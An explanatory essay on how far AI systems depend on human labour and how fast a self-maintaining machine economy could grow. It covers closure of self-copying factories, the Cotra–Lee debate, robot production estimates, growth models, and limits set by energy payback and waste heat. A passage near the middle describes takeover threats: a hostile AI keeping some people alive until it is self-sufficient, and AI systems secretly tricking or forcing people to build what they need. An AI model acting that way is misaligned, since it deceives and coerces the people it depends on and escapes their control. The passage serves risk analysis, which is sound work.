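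Nobody can test whether machines could maintain themselves without people. Cotra expects a period when a few people still work in scattered roles across the AI industry and it is unclear whether machines could manage without them.

### What would fail first

If people vanished today, most AI would stop within days. The times in this table are rough engineering judgements, since nobody seems to have studied the whole chain.

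| What has to keep running | What fails first | Roughly when | Human work that is hardest to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | balance between supply and demand after a fault | days | restarting after a blackout, repairing lines over a wide area |
| Coal and gas plants | fuel deliveries | days | mining and transport, repairs in cramped spaces |
| Nuclear plants | automatic shutdown when the grid fails | days | refuelling and safety inspections |
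| Solar farms | electronics that convert the current | years | replacing worn-out equipment |
| Cooling | pumps, filters and seals | weeks to months | finding unusual faults |
| Chips and servers | single parts at once, most of the stock later | years | making new chips |
| Chip factories | power, pure gases and machine settings | hours to days | knowing how to correct each machine |
| Mines and refineries | vehicles and worn parts | hours to days, though stocks last longer | varied work at thousands of remote sites |
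| Robots | joints, motors and batteries | weeks to months | repairing and replacing the robots |

Without people, the grid would fail quickly, but a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries wouldn't need it. Panels can last about 30 years. Suppose such a site had 10,000 chips and 9% of the working ones failed each year (an assumed rate). Without replacements, half would be gone in a little over seven years. Capable robots could replace the failed chips by bringing in about 900 a year from abandoned data centres, where millions would be unused. A small population of AI systems might therefore last for decades, as long as the stored chips still worked and the robots could repair one another.

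It would then have decades to rebuild a chip industry, which could be much simpler than the present one. Chipmakers buy EUV machines because they need to print enormous numbers of chips quickly. Electron-beam lithography, which draws each circuit with a beam of electrons, is far slower but uses simpler machines. AI systems with no customers could accept the slower output. This route to survival is plausible in principle, but it requires robots that can do skilled repairs and chemistry without help, which no robot today can do.

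### Closure and the last few per cent

Engineers who design self-copying factories use "closure" to mean the share of its own needs that a system can supply. The best-known design is a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon, from a 1980 NASA summer study published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Robots would pave the ground with melted soil and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would extract the elements. Other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

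Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimate that the seed would need about 1.7 megawatts and could make its own mass in a year. They describe the figures as crude and the design as a proof of principle. For full closure, the factory would need to meet three conditions:

- **Matter:** it can make every part from the materials around it.
- **Energy:** it can power the whole process.
- **Information:** it can control the whole process.

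Making every part also means making the tools that make the parts, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out. Each gap in production calls for another machine, which may itself need parts the factory can't make. If each part on the list adds g new parts on average, a list of N parts grows in the same way as the repair hours of machines that maintain one another:

> total parts = N ÷ (1 − g)

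Making a part takes machines, which have parts of their own that the factory must also be able to make. Let g be the average number of new parts that each part adds to the list in this way. If g is 0.9, a list of 10,000 parts grows to 100,000. If g is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't make all its own parts.

People usually quote a figure of 90–96% closure from this work. Freitas and Zachary took it from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves, so it isn't a result for the lunar seed. The remaining 4–10%, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and might include ball bearings, precision instruments and microchips.

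Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95% of the mass of a copy of itself (95% closure), so each copy needs 5 tons of imported parts. The imports hardly matter at first, as long as supplies keep coming. But if the number of factories doubles every year, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years, and the last doubling takes 2,560 tons of imports. If suppliers can send only 50 tons a year, growth is limited to ten new factories a year, however many existing ones are ready to build. If supplies stop, the factories can build only one more copy for every 5 tons of parts in the stockpile.

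| Closure | Imports per copy | Copies from a 100-ton stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10 |
| 95% | 5 tons | 20 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 100 |
| 100% | none | no limit |

Keeping the number of factories constant would still use up the stockpile of imported parts. If each factory lasts 20 years and wears out at a steady rate, 1,024 of them need 256 tons of these parts a year, so a 100-ton stockpile would last less than five months.

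Near-complete closure greatly helps a system that still has suppliers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites a calculation that 96% closure would cut the material sent to the Moon 25-fold. Similarly, Binder says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Under Cotra's test there are no suppliers or workers, so a system that lacked one essential part or skill would eventually stop.

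Measuring closure by weight also understates how hard the last few per cent are to make. Freitas and Merkle explain that a chip factory needs many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, so chips come first on everyone's list of parts to import. An AI population could make 99.9% of its hardware by weight and still be unable to make the chips it runs on.

Rare materials cause a similar problem. For each element, Freitas and Zachary calculate how much soil the factory must process per kilogram of finished machine:

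> soil needed = element's share of the machine ÷ (extraction efficiency × element's share of the soil)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine is 30% iron and 1% copper, and the soil is 12% iron and 0.001% copper. At an extraction efficiency of 93%, each kilogram of machine would need 2.7 kilograms of soil for its iron and about 1,075 for its copper. The copper, though only 1% of the machine, raises the amount of digging about 400-fold. Full closure would take 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine for the lunar seed, which would use only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for a factory that used the 84 elements of American industry. A self-sufficient system would therefore do well to use few materials, but today's chip industry uses a great many.

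Full closure is clearly possible with people. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit once made nearly every part of its cars, using ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations. The world economy makes all its own machines. According to the NASA study, machines already reproduce, "but only with human help". The economy still depends on people for labour and control.

### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

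Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, they trace most of their disagreement to a few practical questions.

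Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by control, which better AI would fix, while Lee thinks their hardware is also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. Binder's evidence favours Cotra here, because amputees can farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

Lee's stronger point is that a human body works for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week costs too much to keep. He also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. In 2020 he wrote that Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunches along pavements, seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still uncommon. Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026)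 similarly warns that a solution that seems to work in a demonstration may prove brittle in real use.

**Could AI learn what workers never wrote down?** Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists have unwritten knowledge of how to keep particular machines working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The training has to happen while the specialists are still there. AI systems could do the trial and error later, but only if they had power and working robots in the meantime.

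**Will companies automate the whole chain?** Lee doubts that replacing a chip factory's staff would raise profits much, because it would save wages but might not make the machines faster. Cotra thinks demand for AI chips will create strong pressure to build more factories, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that the United States lacks trained workers for them. In 2026 lithography machines and memory were scarcer than factory staff, which supports Lee. However, the suppliers that limit ASML's output of lithography machines also need trained staff, so automation could help there.

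Collier also asked who would bother to automate the thousands of minor industries that supply the chip industry. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots, which could do many rare jobs without special training for each. Without such robots, her ten-year forecast probably fails, unless AI invents a stranger alternative. She takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI could design tiny self-copying machines based on biology, though Lee thinks this might take decades.

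Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, or roughly 1% of the world's workers. She can imagine millions of robots reducing this to thousands. Lee can't imagine this, because the remaining jobs are spread across the world. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. He thinks AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, but that this society would need tens of millions of people.

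Lee's case seems stronger on timing, because it rests on how slowly physical products have spread, while Cotra's depends on several kinds of progress happening together. But Lee's examples are machines with narrow skills, and a robot that could learn most jobs would attract far more investment than those machines. Both would change their minds given certain evidence. Cotra would watch progress in robot hands and the share of work that machines do at companies such as TSMC. Lee would watch progress in humanoid robots, because he expects specialised machines to keep needing people beside them.

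### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra splits automation into three milestones. Each compares an industry's output with and without people:

> adequacy: output without people > 0
>
> parity: output without people > output without AI
>
> supremacy: output without people > output with both

The example below uses invented numbers for an industry that produces 100 units when people and AI work together.

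| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 40 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 5 |

By this measure, no major industry has reached even adequacy. Modern farms would lose most of their output without tractors, but all of it without people. Computers have reached supremacy in chess, since a human partner now adds nothing to their play.

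Cotra applies the milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it had already happened. The milestone would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that.

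Adequacy in production is a slightly weaker condition than self-sufficiency. If machines working alone made 1 million chips a year while 4 million wore out, they would have reached adequacy, but the stock of chips would shrink. Self-sufficient AI has to replace every essential part at least as fast as it fails. Supremacy is a much stronger condition, in which human help would only slow production down.

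Cotra thinks that once AI research no longer needs people, production will depend mainly on putting AI to work in enough places and making enough machines for it to control. Making the machines could take years.

### How quickly factories could build the robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI consider how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are a better guide, with 81,000 made in 2025 and output doubling every ten months.

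They first looked at what happened to other products when demand jumped.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
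| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

From the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière take an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Three years later, yearly output would be roughly

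> 200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million, to 200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million

They round this to 10–30 million.

The second method, which counts factories and parts, gives lower numbers. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

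The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Each humanoid in the calculation needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold. They conclude that making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5–10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

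Lee's worries about hands and wear could lower these numbers a lot. Very dexterous hands might triple the reducers in each robot, which would cut 5–10 million to about 1.7–3.3 million if reducers were the limit. Wear matters even more, because

> working robots = robots made per year × years each one lasts

With production of 7.5 million robots a year, the stock would reach 37.5 million if each robot lasted five years. If they lasted one week and nobody could repair them, only about 144,000 would be working at any time. With a one-year life, the stock would be 7.5 million. Working around the clock at human speed, those 7.5 million robots could supply the hours of about 30 million people, which is in the range of Cotra's guess for the workforce behind today's AI.

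So robot production doesn't rule out her ten-year forecast. But the scenario starts with a leap in ability at the end of 2027, which Denain and Rivière assume rather than predict. People run the factories throughout, and the scenario leaves out robots that build more robots, which would speed up later growth.

### The leverage that people would lose

People can bargain with those who need their work. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil money need their people less and often ignore them. He warns that every state could become like an oil state if machines produced the wealth and fought the wars.

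Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions may outlast the need that helped to create them. The comparison may also understate the risk, because even an oil state needs soldiers and police who could refuse an order, while a fully automated state would not. Binder thinks the result would depend on politics, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals for everyone.

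Most people could lose the leverage their labour gives them well before AI became self-sufficient. Suppose AI still needed 100,000 people to repair chip factories and mines, but machines did nearly all other work. Those 100,000 could stop everything by going on strike, while the rest of humanity would have little labour to withhold.

Self-sufficiency matters most for the danger that AI could kill everyone. Cotra argues that until AI systems can maintain themselves, killing all humans would also destroy the AI systems. A hostile AI that wanted to survive would therefore have to keep at least some people alive. This would not protect people from an AI that didn't mind shutting down or wrongly believed it could manage alone.

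The need for human labour wouldn't stop AI from taking power. Cotra grants that AI systems could control the world while people still did essential physical jobs, much as human rulers have always depended on the labour of those they ruled. The AI systems could also trick or force people into building what they needed to become self-sufficient, perhaps in secret. She therefore wants researchers to track how many people AI depends on. An AI system that needs a million workers in many countries would have to win or keep their cooperation, while one that needs only a thousand could rely on a small group of willing or frightened helpers.

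## How fast a self-maintaining machine economy could grow, and what would stop it

Machines that could make everything they need could also make more of themselves, and each new batch could help build the next. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise economic growth. The pace of growth depends on how long the machines take to reproduce themselves and their factories and power plants.

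### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. At that rate, all its sectors grow at the same pace.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and power plants, and machines do all the work. Building a machine takes half a machine-year of work. Building a power plant takes five machine-years, and each plant powers ten machines. Every new machine therefore needs a tenth of a plant, which takes another half machine-year:

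> growth rate = 1 ÷ (work per machine + work per plant ÷ machines per plant) = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 5 ÷ 10) = 1 per year

New machines start work at once, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or about eight months. If a tenth of the machines and plants wear out each year, the growth rate falls from 1 to 0.9 per year and the doubling time rises to about nine months. If people also consume half of the output left after replacements, the growth rate halves and the doubling time rises to about 18 months.

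An economy with the wrong mix of machines and power plants starts more slowly. With 1,000 machines but only 50 power plants, half the machines would have no electricity. The other 500 would first have to build 50 more plants, which would take about four months even if each finished plant immediately powered ten idle machines.

### Binder's calculation for American industry

Binder applied this method to the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. One entry, for example, gives the dollars' worth of aluminium in a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. For every product, the model requires

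> output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

The maximum growth rate is the one at which all these equations hold together and nobody consumes anything.

Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Output then doubles roughly every year. If the economy reinvests only half its output, doubling takes 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling takes closer to two years than one, even with full reinvestment.

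The longer series behind Binder's article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows what each assumption adds. The doubling times below, in years, come from its growth rates.

| Costs and delays, added one after another | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
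| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In Binder's series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by about 40%, so that doubling takes 1.5 years instead of 0.9 in factories that run round the clock. Binder nevertheless claims in his article that even a rise this large would not affect growth significantly.

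A tenfold rise is quite possible. The series assumes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can match a human brain, so one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which are ten to a thousand times higher.

Coarser tables for 18 rich countries give similar results. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, the doubling time with free labour ranges from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. So the result isn't peculiar to American industry.

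But the model also treats the United States as a closed economy that could make everything it now imports. It adds up machinery in dollars, so it can't show a shortage of one particular machine. An economy might have plenty of machine tools and still wait years for ASML's lithography machines.

### Getting there from today's economy

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would make up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% now, and machinery 17.1%, up from 1.1%. American factories and offices now mostly serve consumers, so machines would first have to build up the industries that produce factories and equipment.

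Binder modelled this change with a simplified table of 71 sectors. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then another two to double again. It grows slowly at first because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment per unit of output. Robot production starts from almost nothing and can multiply much faster.

Even a doubling time of four years would be a large acceleration. World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, and at that rate it doubles in 23 years. But Binder's calculation starts when AI can already do every job, so it doesn't give a date for the first doubling.

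### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of a machine economy into three stages. Its account starts earlier, while people still do the physical work.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | people following AI's instructions | output rises about tenfold | gaps between average and top workers and firms |
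| Autonomous robot factories | robots and other machines | doubles in about a year at first | how much factories produce for their cost |
| Nanotechnology | tiny machines that build very small structures | doubles in days or weeks | how fast small animals multiply |

The tenfold gain in the first stage comes from making workers twice as productive, organising firms three times as well and doubling the number of people in manual jobs. According to a summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, the whole gain could happen within a few years.

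That looks too optimistic. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a factory near the top of its industry produces only about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. Only about a third of the difference in productivity between good and bad factories comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management. Workers also can't produce ten times as many goods without enough energy and materials to make them.

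For robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar compare the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturers produced in 2022 with their $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, manufacturers would need about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Better control by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

The other method starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year, which repays its cost in five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years, though cheap AI engineering might then halve it.

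Both methods give estimates close to Binder's, but this is weak confirmation because Binder was one of the people who suggested the first method. The paper that uses these methods also gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years" at the end of its appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth could then speed up, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in just over five years. It would become infinite after six years if this pattern continued, so some physical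 limit has to end it.

Davidson and Hadshar look at how fast animals reproduce to find that limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. But animals eat food that other organisms have already made. A machine economy would have to collect its own energy, mine its ores and make its chips.

### The limit set by energy payback

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar panels set a minimum doubling time, because a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until it has collected enough energy to make the copy's panels.

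If all the output of solar panels goes into making more panels, each year's new capacity equals the existing capacity divided by the energy payback time. Therefore

> growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time
>
> doubling time = 0.69 × payback time

Panels that take one year to generate the energy used to make them could double in number in about eight months. Doubling takes less than a year because the new panels also supply energy for making more.

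The factories, robots and chips that make the panels take energy to build too. Let T be the payback time of the panels in years, and g the growth rate. Let F be the energy, in gigawatt-years, needed to build the factories, robots and chips that can make enough panels each year to supply one gigawatt on average. For every gigawatt already installed, the economy adds g gigawatts of panels a year. Its factories must also grow at rate g, so it adds g × g of factory capacity. If all the energy goes into this growth, then

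> 1 = T × g + F × g²

The table uses a payback time of one year and invented values for F.

| Energy to build the factories, robots and chips (F) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 11 months |
| 2 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| 6 | 0.33 | 25 months |

If half the electricity went to other uses, such as heating homes, the 1 in the formula would become 0.5. With F at 2, doubling would then take 27 months.

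Building a solar panel factory today adds little to the energy needed per panel, because the factory makes panels for decades. In an economy that doubled every year, half of the factories would be less than a year old and would have made few panels.

The payback limit also provides a check on Binder's results. For an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of batteries, his series gives a growth rate of 0.45 a year, using equipment costs projected for 2030. This is possible only if the panels return the energy used to make them and the batteries within 2.2 years. Panels with an EROI of 10 and a 30-year life take about three years, which is too slow. Better panels might meet the requirement. Machines could also make lighter panels that wear out sooner, since a 30-year life has little advantage in an economy growing this fast.

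### Objections to rapid growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and don't find them decisive. Binder's figures can be used to test several of these objections.

**Some tasks may stay hard to automate.** Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that these "weak links" restrain growth. They find that automation has helped mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. As machines do more of the work, total output depends more on the tasks people still do. Their figures are preliminary.

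Binder replies that if machines did 19 of every 20 tasks, the freed workers could do the rest until production had grown 20-fold, which is just over four doublings. He expects that machines would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. His reply works well for simple jobs but less well for repairing a lithography machine, which takes years to learn. A shortage of one such rare skill could hold up the whole chip industry.

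**Factories and power plants take time to build.** If new equipment starts work only after a delay of d years, and the growth rate without delay is r, then

> g = r × e^(−g × d)

Delays slow growth but don't stop it. With r at 1, the doubling time rises from 8 months with no delay to 12 months with a half-year delay, 20 with a two-year delay and 31 with a five-year delay. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and robots working day and night might build as quickly elsewhere.

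However, Binder's series leaves out waiting lists and assumes that permits take no time. The long wait for gas turbines comes mainly from full order books. A rush to build robot factories would create similar queues for other equipment, at least until manufacturers expanded.

**Miners would have to dig poorer ore.** As the best deposits run out, mines need more equipment for each ton of metal. The series estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per ton in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75, because mining these metals is a small part of the economy.

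Some rare metals could be harder to replace. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but they would still need some for electronics.

Oil is a much tighter limit. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and building a second economy the size of today's would take 700–1,000 billion. An economy five times the size would take at least 2,500 billion. Replacing fossil fuels lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.4 with nuclear power, or to 1.5 with solar panels and four-hour batteries. The solar figure may be too low for factories that run all night.

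**Binder's estimate is too slow in some ways because the tables describe factories run by people.** Machines need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Cheap robot labour would also make some old methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less equipment per ton of steel, so a robot economy could build copies of it faster.

In the third part of the series, combining old and new methods with other savings gives a doubling time of four to eight months. This is much less certain than the one-year estimate, because only 97 of the 398 industries are similar enough to their older versions to compare, and the calculation doesn't repeat the earlier adjustments for scarce ore and oil.

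**Governments could forbid it.** Binder thinks a ban would eventually fail because the countries that allowed robots would soon be much richer. Suppose two countries start at the same size. One reinvests all its output and grows at 0.8 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second.

Restrictions have worked when only a few companies could supply something essential, as with the EUV machines that Chinese chipmakers can't buy. A country that couldn't buy or make advanced chips would be unable to start a machine economy. Local resistance may also spread further than Binder expects, as the votes against data centres suggest.

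None of these replies shows that rapid growth is likely. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 signs of explosive growth and finds no decisive evidence that such growth has begun.

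### Running out of land

Solar power on land could support only about six doublings of the world's energy use, even if panels replaced every farm, forest and city. If a hectare of panels produces 100 kilowatts on average, as assumed earlier, covering all the world's land would yield about 1,500 terawatts, compared with the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses now. Covering 5% of the land would allow fewer than two doublings. Panels that produced four times as much per hectare would add two doublings in either case.

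Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for 100 trillion humanoids that each draw 100 watts. Together they would draw about 10,000 terawatts, nearly seven times what solar panels covering all the land would supply. The robots would need panels at sea or in orbit, or another source of energy.

### Waste heat

Nuclear plants need far less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

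Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre to a disc as wide as Earth, or 173,000 terawatts. Earth reflects about 30% and absorbs the remaining 121,000. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, and the average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15°C), so

> warming ≈ 288 × [(1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]

The table assumes that all the energy adds new heat, as nuclear power and fossil fuels do. It leaves out greenhouse gases and changes in clouds and ice.

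| Doublings from today | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,280 terawatts | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 10 | 20,500 terawatts | 17% | 11°C |
| 13 | 164,000 terawatts | 135% | 69°C |

Energy use would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after about six doublings and exceed the total after about thirteen. Mullan and Haqq-Misra reach similar estimates in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018), calculating direct warming of 7°C at about 12,000 terawatts and 12°C at about 22,000.

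At ordinary growth rates, these limits are centuries away. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, calculates that energy use growing 2.3% a year would match the sunlight Earth absorbs in roughly 400 years. He uses this to show how absurd endless growth would be, and expects growth in energy use to stop much sooner. At 1% a year, Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, according to Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024).

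A machine economy could reach the same limits within decades. If its energy use doubled in four years, then in two, and then every 18 months, it would double six times in 12 years and thirteen times in about 23.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin limit" at which waste heat would heat Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Warming of several degrees would already do enormous harm, so a machine economy that still needed people, or whose owners cared about them, would have to stop growing much earlier.

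Economic growth can continue after energy use stops growing. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, by Anup Malani and colleagues, combines simple economic and physical models and finds that waste heat either never limits growth or limits it within a few hundred years, depending on the assumptions. In the optimistic cases, people get more value from each unit of energy. Binder's machine economy grows by making more physical goods, so it is less able to avoid the limit this way.

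Solar panels can add heat to the planet, because dark panels absorb sunlight that pale ground would have reflected. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that solar and wind power are safe because they only redirect heat that the Sun already supplies, but this is only partly true of solar panels. Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and panels reflect 10%. The panels then absorb an extra 25% of the sunlight, and a typical panel turns 20% into electricity, so solar power would add about 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A nuclear plant adds about three, because it turns about a third of its heat into electricity. Solar panels on dark ground or water would add much less heat than those on sand.

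### Moving growth into space

Machines could avoid both limits by moving factories and computers off Earth. Zhu and Zhu propose this for data centres, but warn that cooling them would take very large radiators. By the earlier estimate for one gigawatt, moving today's 20 terawatts into orbit would take about 58,000 square kilometres of solar panels and at least 22,000 of radiators, together about the area of Austria. Machines would have to launch this equipment, which would add some heat to Earth, or make it from material on the Moon or asteroids.

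The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 44 doublings above today's energy use. That is about 31 more doublings than Earth allows, enough for about 31 more years of growth if energy use doubled annually. After that, machines would have to spread to other stars. Because they could not travel faster than light, the volume of space they could reach would grow at most with the cube of time, so their energy use could not keep doubling at a steady rate.
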